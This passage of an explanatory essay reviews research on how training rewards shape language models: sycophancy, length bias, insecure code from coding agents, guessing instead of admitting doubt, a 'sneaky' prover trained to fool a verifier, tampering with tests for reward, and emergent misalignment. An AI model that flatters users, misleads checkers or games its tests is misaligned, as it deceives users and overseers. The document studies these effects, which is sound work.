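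The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 to use one for feedback on emails they had written. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. But the emails ended up about equally good with every version, and people changed their opinions about equally often.

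A company that trained on these ratings would push its model away from the accuracy-first version. It would not necessarily push the model towards extreme flattery, because people did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. The results also do not show that people dislike accuracy, since the policy questions had no correct answers. The accuracy-first version was also told to point out problems in people's reasoning, so participants may have disliked its manner.

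Other studies have found that sycophantic AI affects what people think and do. Naveed and Fain describe work by Cheng and colleagues in which it made people in personal conflicts more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic political conversations made people's views more extreme and more certain. Bo and colleagues found that sycophantic help made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions in a technical task.

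### How much comes from the objective

Training for approval also improves attributes that nobody names. If raters prefer coherent answers, training also increases whatever else tends to accompany coherence. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other before it was trained, and training made this rarer. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Removing human approval from training would also remove these improvements.

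There is also evidence that much sycophancy is present before any training on preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran the same three sycophancy tests on copies of three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, that developers had published after every stage of training. The tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often it agreed with a user's opinions, and how far it protected a user's self-image when giving advice.

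Before preference training, models trained on example answers already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after it. Across the nine combinations of model and test, preference training raised the score in four, by 4.2 percentage points on average, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. The largest later increase came from training on checkable results, which did not use human approval as its reward and raised OLMo 3's rate of agreement with users' opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%.

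This mixed result is roughly what the covariance rule would predict, since the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured agreement on only a minority of questions. Agreement may also have had little room to increase, because SmolLM3 already agreed with users' opinions 92% of the time before the preference stage, and training is slow to change a default that nearly all outputs share.

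The researchers also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to agreeing with the user, and measured how strongly different texts activated it. For all three models, the answers that raters chose in the preference data activated it more than the ones they rejected, so the preferences favoured sycophancy somewhat. But the example answers activated it about as strongly as the preference data, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many of them.

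These findings do not conflict with those of Wen and colleagues, who measured a different attribute. They tested whether wrong answers could survive three minutes of checking, which depends on the checkers, and rewarding true correctness instead of the checkers' approval removed most of the effect. A habit of agreeing with people can come from imitating agreeable text, in which case a better reward would keep training from strengthening the habit but would not remove it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops preference training from increasing it, but this method, too, works only for an attribute that engineers have thought to measure.

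Approval may still have played a part earlier. Larger commercial models, which had themselves gone through preference training, wrote many of the example answers used to train the three small models. Some of what looks like an inherited habit could therefore be a by-product of another company's training objective. As a first check, Yang, Zehr and colleagues measured a public collection of human preferences and found that it activated the sycophancy direction less than either the example answers or the preference data did. This is slight evidence against human taste as the cause, but it does not show what the commercial models' raters rewarded.

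## Length as a by-product, and brevity as a target

Length is one of the easiest attributes to track through training because a program can count the words in every answer. Training for approval used to make answers longer, although nobody had asked for that, and developers now train some models to write less.

### How much of the reward was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a small Llama model on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to general questions, Stack uses votes on answers to technical questions, and RLCD pairs better and worse replies that a model wrote on request. The researchers measured length in *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model writes one at a time.

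To separate length from other improvements, one study grouped answers of similar length and compared the average reward in each group before and after training. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length.

| Training data | Average length before and after (tokens) | Comparisons in which the longer answer won | Correlation of reward with length | Share of the reward gain not due to length |
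|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 55.7% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 59.6% | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 63.1% | 0.67 | 27% |

The Stack figure probably looks better than it should, because the model's answers were already close to the length limit before training and had little room to grow.

The WebGPT raters only slightly preferred longer answers, but the reward model strongly favoured them. Singhal and colleagues found that it learned little from most comparisons and made confident predictions on a few easy ones, where the longer answer usually won. Its confident mistakes also usually favoured the longer answer. They measured the correlation of 0.72 between reward and length among eight answers to the same question, and the covariance rule turns this kind of correlation into a shift in length.

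They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. Against the untrained model, this version won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, while ordinary training won 58% and 63%. The judges were language models, which often favour long answers. But picking the longest of eight drafts won only 48% and 52%, although the picked drafts were longer, so training on length must have improved something else as well. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the model lengthened its answers by describing more.

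### Holding length fixed

The AlpacaEval benchmark has a GPT-4 model choose between the tested model's answer and a fixed model's answer to each of 805 instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which corrects the scores for length, showed how easily length sways that choice. GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when prompted for as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when prompted to be concise.

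They fitted a regression in which the log-odds of winning depend on the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the difference in length to zero then estimates how often the model would win with answers as long as its opponent's. This narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena's human voters from 0.94 to 0.98. The concise answers still lost more often than they won, possibly because some bias remained, because the model cut useful content, or both. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that changing the requested length could still move one model's corrected score between 23% and 29%.

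Another correction changes training. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, studied a method that trains the generator directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In one of their datasets, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, yet the trained model's answers were about twice as long. They subtracted a charge of α per token from the reward, so the ideal solution becomes

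π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^((r(y) − α · length)/λ) / Z.

With α = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, two of the values tested, ten extra tokens cut an answer's odds to 37% of what they would otherwise be. With this length penalty, the KL penalty could be weakened without making answers longer. The resulting models' win rates were up to about 20% better than those of models that reached the same average length through a strong KL penalty. Since the average lengths matched, the judge's preference for long answers cannot explain the improvement. A related method in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) made outputs 10–40% shorter and improved performance.

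### Charging a model for its words

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, revived the problem. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that under a pass-or-fail reward, a correct answer gets the same reward whether it takes 50 tokens or 2,000. In the ideal solution, length would then increase only to the extent that correct answers tend to be longer than wrong ones. In practice, *Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues) found that models trained this way write more and more unnecessary reasoning, even for simple requests. One likely explanation is that long working helps on hard problems, and the habit carries over to easy ones because the network uses the same parameters for both.

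Developers respond by putting length into the reward. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, gives this formula for a run that completes its task with n tokens:

reward = 1 if n ≤ N, and 1 − α · ln(n/N) if n > N.

N is the length allowed without penalty, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The count includes reasoning, messages to the user and instructions to tools. The penalty applies only to successful runs, so a failed run gains nothing by being short.

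Putting this reward into the e^(r/λ) formula gives a simple rule. If two successful runs both exceed the allowance, training multiplies the odds of the longer against the shorter by

(shorter length / longer length)^(α/λ).

With α/λ = 2, a run twice as long as another keeps only a quarter of its former odds.

Other designs try not to penalize the longer answers that hard problems need. *ERR+* (2026) compares each answer's length with that of other answers to the same prompt. The Adaptive Length Penalty, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews, estimates difficulty from how often the model's attempts succeed and penalizes length more on easy prompts.

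AI companies seldom publish such details. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) confirms that the company used training, among other tools, to make Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy, but gives no formula.

### What competes for the same words

A length penalty makes the parts of an answer compete for words, as features and security competed for the team's 100 hours. Anything the checker ignores now lowers the reward. A caveat, a source, or an explanation that helps the reader but not the model does not change whether the final number matches the answer key. Telling the user that the question rests on a mistake also uses words, and the checker may not reward it.

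The formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose a bare answer takes 200 tokens, which is already over the allowance, and the checker passes it with or without some extra text. If half of the starting model's answers included the extra, training would leave it in this share:

| Extra text | Share that keep it at α/λ = 2 | Share that keep it at α/λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A source (30 tokens) | 43% | 20% |
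| A caveat (40 tokens) | 41% | 14% |
| Correction of a false premise (60 tokens) | 37% | 7% |
| Explained steps (200 tokens) | 20% | 0.1% |

The lengths and strengths are invented, but the order holds generally because the longest extras lose the most. Steps that help the model reach the right answer are partly protected, since dropping them makes the model succeed less often.

### What happens when training rewards brevity

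A crude length penalty can reduce accuracy. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often makes models perform worse. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares several penalty designs on mathematics. A uniform penalty on every reasoning step badly reduced accuracy on AIME, a difficult competition, probably because it discouraged the long reasoning that such problems need. A penalty that varied with the value of each step cut the average reasoning length from 4,676 to 3,486 tokens with no loss of accuracy.

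Fewer researchers have looked at attributes beyond accuracy. The most varied evidence comes from *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, an informal account of a two-week research sprint in early 2026 by Luc Feron and a co-author. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems and gave correct answers a lower reward when they were long compared with other correct answers to the same problem. The model's accuracy on AIME problems held up, so a developer who tested only mathematics would have seen a model that was just as good and cheaper to run.

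Training also changed the model's behavior on other tasks, such as counting the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained only one. Before training, the model was right 94% of the time, usually by reciting and checking every word. Afterwards it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had skimmed paragraph by paragraph. The difference is a little over two standard errors, so chance could account for some of it. When told to work step by step, the model returned to its old method, so training had changed its default without removing the ability.

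On requests involving fraud and deception, the trained models gave more curt refusals and fewer with an explanation, while their total refusal rate barely changed. A language model judged their responses to 100 ordinary chat requests, and its ratings showed no clear change in invented facts, confusion or tone.

Studies disagree about how length penalties affect the reasoning itself. Feron and his co-author gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Length-penalised models were more likely to admit in their reasoning that the answer depended on the hint. An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, had found the opposite, but it searched for words such as "professor", which also counts reasoning that mentions the hint and then claims to set it aside. When Feron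 and his co-author applied a similar measure to the earlier paper's models, they mostly reproduced its results, so the disagreement seems to be largely about what counts as an admission.

Admitting the influence of a hint is also different from being readable, and the researchers did not test whether people could follow the shortened reasoning. They also did not count how often answers stated their uncertainty, which the caveat example suggests is the attribute to worry about most. All of their models were small, and they warn that the results may not carry over to larger ones.

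### What happens when a prompt asks for brevity

A prompt doesn't change the model, so its effects end when someone deletes the instruction, but they can still be large. In *Phare* (2025), Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues tested 17 models on questions drawn from satirical articles and joke posts. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party won an election. No country had such a plan, but a model could name one and invent a secret agreement.

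Some prompts were neutral and others asked for short answers, with several wordings of each. Three language models judged by majority vote whether an answer presented the false story as true. For 11 of the 17 models, short-answer prompts made the results significantly worse, by up to 20%. The counts suggest that each question was asked with only one type of prompt, so a difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions could have increased or reduced the measured effect. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

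Dora (2025) suggests in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, a post by the company behind the test, that a good rebuttal needs more words than a brief answer allows. This can only be part of the explanation, because a rebuttal can be as short as "no country has announced that." An instruction to answer in a few words may also lead a model to treat the question as answerable. The test counted both admissions of ignorance and firm corrections as passes, so it does not show whether brief answers express less doubt.

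Even a carefully tested instruction can reduce quality. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the line internally for several weeks and found no loss in quality. After users complained, it removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

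The complaints are weak evidence about the length limit, since Anthropic also traced them to a lower default level of reasoning effort and a bug that deleted earlier reasoning. But the 3% drop came from a test of the prompt line alone.

### When a shorter answer loses nothing

Some of the words that training adds are useless. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 after ordinary training and 203 from the untrained model. Judges preferred the answers from balanced training to those from ordinary training 57% of the time. Balancing failed on WebGPT, where the reward model did little better than guessing, and on RLCD, where its scores still correlated with length.

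Long reasoning can even reduce accuracy. *When More Is Less* (Wu et al., 2026) attributes this to errors accumulating across steps. If each step had a 1% chance of introducing an error that the model never repairs, 20 steps would all be correct 82% of the time, and 60 steps only 55% of the time. In *Shorten After You're Right* (2026), a length penalty applied only to correct answers, and only once accuracy was steadily improving, shortened responses to logic puzzles by 40% while performance rose by 14 points. On mathematics, responses became 33% shorter with no loss in performance. *LEASH* (2026), which tightens the penalty when answers exceed a target length and relaxes it when they fall below, reports 60% shorter reasoning with competitive results on mathematics, coding and following instructions.

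In these tasks, a checker can test nearly everything the reader wants, but in writing it can't. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) found that a length penalty improved both accuracy and efficiency on a yes-or-no question about stories, but its authors expect the two to be harder to balance in long-form writing.

Whether a shortened output loses anything sometimes depends on how the user will use it. Feron and his co-author asked their most compressed model to move one method out of a class of code and return the whole class. It often made the change correctly and then stopped, leaving out later methods that needed no editing. When they reordered the code so that a later method did need editing, the model included it. The omission would not matter to a developer who only wanted to see the change, but pasting the result over the old file would delete working code. The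 omission did not appear in the model's reasoning.

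## What training for task success leaves out

An automatic test that used the missing methods would have caught their absence from that class of code. Developers train coding models on tests of this kind. Two programs with the same test results earn the same reward, whether the reward is 1 for passing every test or the share of tests passed.

### What a passing login function can hide

The login function could pass its tests with any of these faults:

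| Attribute | Possible fault | Why the tests still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Security | No limit on wrong guesses | No test sends many wrong passwords in a row |
| Readability | One long function does everything | The tests compare only inputs and outputs |
| Documentation | No note explains how to change the session length | Comments have no effect when the code runs |
| Edits outside the request | The model also rewrote the password-reset page | No test covers that page |
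| Honesty about doubt | The model guessed which password format the shop's old accounts use | The old format does not appear in the test accounts |

By the covariance rule, training on the tests changes these attributes only to the extent that they correlate with passing. The base model may therefore have learned a fault in the finished code from human code, before this stage of training. Human programmers may make the same mistake just as often. Comparing one model before and after training can show that training caused a fault, but most studies of coding agents test only the finished agents.

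Engineers can add a missing attribute to the reward, but this works only if a checker can detect it and the model's outputs differ in it. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a reward that gives tests 60% of the weight and security 40%, with security measured by Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for risky patterns. In a pilot evaluation, Bandit found no problems in any program, so every program got the full security score. A term that is the same for every program cancels out of the e^(r/λ) formula, so it cannot make one program more probable than another. A search for risky code would also fail to detect that a lockout is missing.

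Rewarding quality alone fails in a different way. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* describes models that learned to write trivial code when reinforcement learning rewarded them on a single automatic quality score, presumably because a program that does almost nothing has few faults to find. Only 70 of the 628 studies in the review measured any aspect of quality other than the one the researchers were trying to improve.

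### Passing the tests and being ready to merge

Open-source projects have a stricter standard than passing tests. A contributor submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a *maintainer*, someone responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it into the code. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two standards in its *Research Update* (2025), using 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each one, and METR checked its work with tests that the agent could not see, written by the human author of the original change.

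It passed them 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed one submission for each of 15 tasks, and found that none was ready to merge. They found these problems:

| Problem | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or wrong | 89% | 75% |
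| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as wordy or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the whole task.

Apart from the main function, the problems were about as common in submissions that passed as in those that failed. If this held in general, these attributes would be almost uncorrelated with passing, and training on the tests would neither fix the problems nor make them much worse. But four passing submissions are too few to show that it does. METR also notes that both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and formatting, and that the agent might have done better with more guidance.

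In a larger follow-up, METR (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed changes to their own projects. The changes were written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems that uses tests to decide whether a solution counts. The maintainers reviewed 265 AI-written changes from five models, all of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them which were which.

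The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so that a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, and the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed. Some rejections were about style or project conventions. In other cases the change had not solved the problem or had broken other code, so the tests had missed faults in the program's behavior as well as in how it was written.

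The comparison with people is unequal. The human changes had already been through review and revision, while each model had one attempt and no feedback. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models.

Neither study shows what part of training produced the gap, but models with nearly equal test scores can differ in attributes that the tests ignore, as the fifty image classifiers did on pixelated photographs. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 problems, yet METR judged GPT-5 substantially weaker in code quality than Anthropic's models. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, so a company can evidently improve it while test scores barely change.

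Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that tests from pull requests may reject valid solutions because they were written to check one particular change. A login function that replies "incorrect password" could fail a test that expects "wrong password". Training on such tests rewards a model for guessing details that nobody specified. METR checked rejected solutions for 27 issues and found this problem in only one.

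The newest model in METR's study dates from September 2025, so the share of unacceptable changes may have fallen since. Test scores have risen, and *Beyond Passing Tests* gives the best score on SWE-bench Verified as 97% on 1 September 2026. OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark in February because its problems were increasingly turning up in training data.

### Code that the same agent must extend

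Poor structure may cause little trouble when an agent writes the code and much more when someone changes it later. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) measures this by having agents repeatedly extend their own programs, across 36 problems with 196 checkpoints. None of the 15 agents tested fully solved any problem, and the best passed 14.8% of the checkpoints.

The researchers tracked *structural erosion*, the concentration of a program's complexity in a few places, and *verbosity*, the amount of redundant code. Erosion increased in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Human code in 473 open-source Python projects also degraded, but less often and by smaller amounts. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded as the human code. Some of this difference may come from review, since established projects have maintainers who reject bad changes.

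Telling the agents to write good code reduced initial erosion and verbosity by up to a third, but the code then got worse at the same rate as without the instruction. One would expect this if training rewarded each task separately, because the reward for one change would not include the difficulty it causes for later ones. However, *SlopCodeBench* tested finished agents and did not vary their training. A reward for a whole series of changes would include some of that difficulty, but only where poor structure made a later test fail.

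A study cited in *Beyond Passing Tests* found a similar pattern in GitHub projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor. Development sped up temporarily, but code complexity and warnings from automatic code checkers rose and stayed higher.

### Code that works but is not secure

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 186 features that human programmers on real projects had first written with a security hole and later repaired. They removed each feature from the code, had a language model write a request that described what the feature should do without mentioning the hole, and gave the request to an agent. Separate tests checked whether the new code worked and whether it was secure.

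The best combination was an agent program called SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet. It wrote working code for 57% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%, so about 79% of its working solutions were insecure.

One task involved part of a login system. Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, checks passwords with a function that takes about the same time whether or not an account has a usable password. The agent's version returned immediately for accounts without one. It gave the right answer, but an attacker could time the replies to learn which usernames exist. A developer who tried a few logins by hand would not notice the difference.

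Telling the agent about the danger helped only a little. Its instructions already included a general reminder about security. The researchers also tried making it choose likely weaknesses from a list before it started, and telling it exactly which type of weakness to avoid:

| Instruction | Working code | Working and secure code | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
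| Agent chooses likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Exact type of weakness named | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

The agent therefore could not easily stop writing insecure code when asked. Some solutions that had been working and secure also stopped working when the agent had to identify weaknesses first, perhaps because it concentrated on security and neglected other requirements.

The results cannot show whether the agents were worse than people, because Zhao and colleagues chose tasks on which the original human code was insecure. Every first human attempt at these tasks therefore failed the security tests, so even an agent with a security hole in 79% of its working code did slightly better.

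There is good evidence that the problem existed before models were trained on tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes an early study of GitHub Copilot, which began as a model trained to predict code. About 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot wrote for risky situations were vulnerable. Another study recreated situations in which programmers had introduced a security hole. Copilot reproduced the hole more often than the repair, though less consistently than a person would.

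Later training may have improved models' ability to write working code without improving the code's security as much. With SWE-agent, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote working code for 37.1% of the tasks, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro. To compare security fairly, Zhao and colleagues used only the tasks that all the models had solved. On those tasks, 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure, averaged over three agent programs, compared with 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. They conclude that current post-training is not enough for security.

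This is weaker evidence than a test of one model before and after training. The two Gemini models probably differ in more than post-training, and with any one agent program, there could have been at most 37 tasks that all the models solved. With SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were more secure than the other Gemini model's.

Agents have improved since, but the problem remains. *Beyond Passing Tests* tested thirteen current models and found that security rises with general capability. Even so, frontier agents wrote working but insecure code for about four in ten of the tasks created by Zhao and colleagues, compared with 45% for SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet.

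### Why pass-or-fail scoring favours a guess

Honesty about doubt differs from the other attributes in the table of faults. Tests ignore documentation, but they give an answer of "I don't know" a score of zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show the consequences in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

Suppose a model would be right with probability c if it answered. Under pass-or-fail scoring, its expected score is c for answering and 0 for abstaining, so answering is better whenever c is above zero. Now suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering becomes

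c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. The choice of t therefore sets how confident a model should be before it answers.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
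| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which seems to be a slip.)

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question, so that a model can adjust to it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know". One was SWE-bench, where a coding agent that asks which password format the old accounts use scores the same as one whose code fails.

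Their argument about benchmarks applies equally to a pass-or-fail reward in training. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering certain questions correctly and abstains on half of them. If training can change only how often it abstains, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of answering by e^(0.1/λ). At λ = 0.05 this is about 7.4, so the model abstains on only 12% of these questions, and nine in ten of its extra answers are wrong.

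Models give false answers even before they are trained on tests. Kalai and colleagues also show that a base model should make some mistakes even if its training text has none, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the base model to give a wrong date for at least 20% of birthdays. They acknowledge research in which post-training, including training on human preferences, reduced some kinds of false statement, but they claim that scoring of this kind keeps models guessing despite such efforts.

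### Refusal before and after training

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested four small open models before and after training on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Each question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The researchers then gave the models unanswerable questions, such as word problems missing a necessary fact.

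All four models refused less often after training. On one set of word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. The same models were tested before and after training, so training caused the drop. Most of the models' refusal rates had little room to fall, however, because they had seldom refused such questions before training.

In a second version of the training, the researchers replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, for which only a refusal earned the reward. The results were:

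| Model | Refusals on unanswerable word problems, ordinary training | Refusals with 10% unanswerable problems | Accuracy on school mathematics, ordinary training | Accuracy with 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% | 80% |

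The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems before it learned to refuse. Accuracy fell by up to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems.

Outside mathematics, three of the models also went from refusing fewer than 10% of unanswerable factual questions to refusing between 70% and 99%. But the only answerable questions tested were about mathematics, so the models may have become more likely to refuse any factual question, answerable or not.

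The new reward also leaves some incentive to guess. If a problem has an answer, refusing still earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that finds the problem too hard does best by guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers, which would change that.

### Correct solutions that people cannot check

Readability can also decline when the reward measures correctness perfectly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for a correct final answer. They then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each of its solutions was correct.

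The model solved more problems as training went on, but it wrote longer solutions that worked through the same problem in several ways. Later, its text became largely unintelligible, although its final answers were still right. People judged the original model's solutions reliably, but they were slower and less accurate with the trained model's, especially on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

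The original model had learned from human-written mathematics and wrote readable solutions, so the loss of readability came from the later training. In the ideal result of that training, any two correct solutions keep their relative odds, however readable each one is. Working a problem several ways may have become more common because it made a correct answer more likely. The unintelligible text is harder to explain this way, and may have come from drift caused by shared parameters, which the small KL penalty was too weak to prevent.

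Kirchner and colleagues then made checkability part of the reward. In each round, they first trained a much smaller model, the *verifier*, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They rewarded the larger model, the *prover*, for solutions that the verifier rated as convincing. These had to be correct when the prover was in its "helpful" role and incorrect when it was in its "sneaky" role. They trained each new verifier on solutions from earlier provers, which made it harder to fool.

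People checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, they could check them as well as the original model's solutions, and the prover was much more accurate than the original model. It was still less accurate than the model trained on correctness alone, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax.

The method needs problems with known answers, and its results depend on the verifier's size. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size worked well, one ten times smaller made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to solutions that were hard to check.

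Rewarding correctness can remove the incentive to hide mistakes without giving the model a reason to write clearly. This could reconcile the result with the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which rewarding true correctness made models less likely to mislead people. That experiment also gave evaluators three to ten minutes instead of 45 seconds, and it measured how often they approved wrong answers.

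Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the tax by separating the model's reasoning from the solution it shows to people. Reasoning models already work roughly like this. The answer can then be short and clear without limiting how the model reasons, but a reward based only on the final result doesn't favor short, clear answers.

A model can also earn the reward by tampering with the tests instead of doing the task, and rewarding that can affect its behaviour well beyond coding.

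## Attributes that spread beyond what was rewarded

Real training departs from the e^(r/λ) formula because a generator uses the same internal numbers, its *weights*, to answer every request. A reward for one kind of request can therefore change the answers to others.

Suppose training rewards an output y to a request x, with reward r against an average of r̄. It moves the weights in the direction that makes y more probable, written ∇ln π(y|x), by an amount proportional to r − r̄. After a small step, the log-probability of some other output y′ to another request x′ has changed by about

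step size × (r − r̄) × [∇ln π(y|x) · ∇ln π(y′|x′)].

The product in brackets measures how much the two directions overlap. It is zero if the two outputs depend on different weights, and positive if a change that helps one also helps the other.

For example, suppose the log-odds that a model uses a rare word are a + b when the prompt contains a certain instruction, and a when it does not. Training that rewards the word only under the instruction raises a and b equally, because both have the same effect on the log-odds there. If the log-odds rise by 2 with the instruction, they rise by 1 without it. The word becomes about 7.4 times as common with the instruction and 2.7 times as common without it, even though training never rewarded it there.

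### Goblins outside the Nerdy personality

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in conversation, and the company began to look into the model's verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the model's answers asked the team to count those words too. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

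This did not look alarming at the time, but the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found them concentrated among users who had chosen the optional "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common there as elsewhere. The personality's instructions to "undercut pretension through playful use of language" explain some of the difference, although they did not call for goblins.

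OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. By the covariance rule, that is enough to make the words more common under the Nerdy prompt.

It does not explain why they became more common elsewhere, because OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as training went on, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. In the a + b example, almost all of the change would be in a, the part that every context shares.

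Developers also often reuse a model's outputs as example answers for later training, so a habit that one reward encourages can spread to models that never received the reward. OpenAI searched the example answers for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of those were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes an instruction that OpenAI added to its coding agent Codex as a stopgap, telling it to keep such creatures out of its answers unless they were clearly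 relevant.

OpenAI does not report a training run without the Nerdy reward, so we cannot tell from its account how much of the spread came from shared weights and how much from reused outputs. Either way, a user choosing among drafts could not have caught the problem, because a single mention of a goblin is harmless and the increase is visible only when mentions are counted across many answers.

### From insecure code to hostile answers

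More serious attributes can spread too. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole. On subjects unrelated to code, the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

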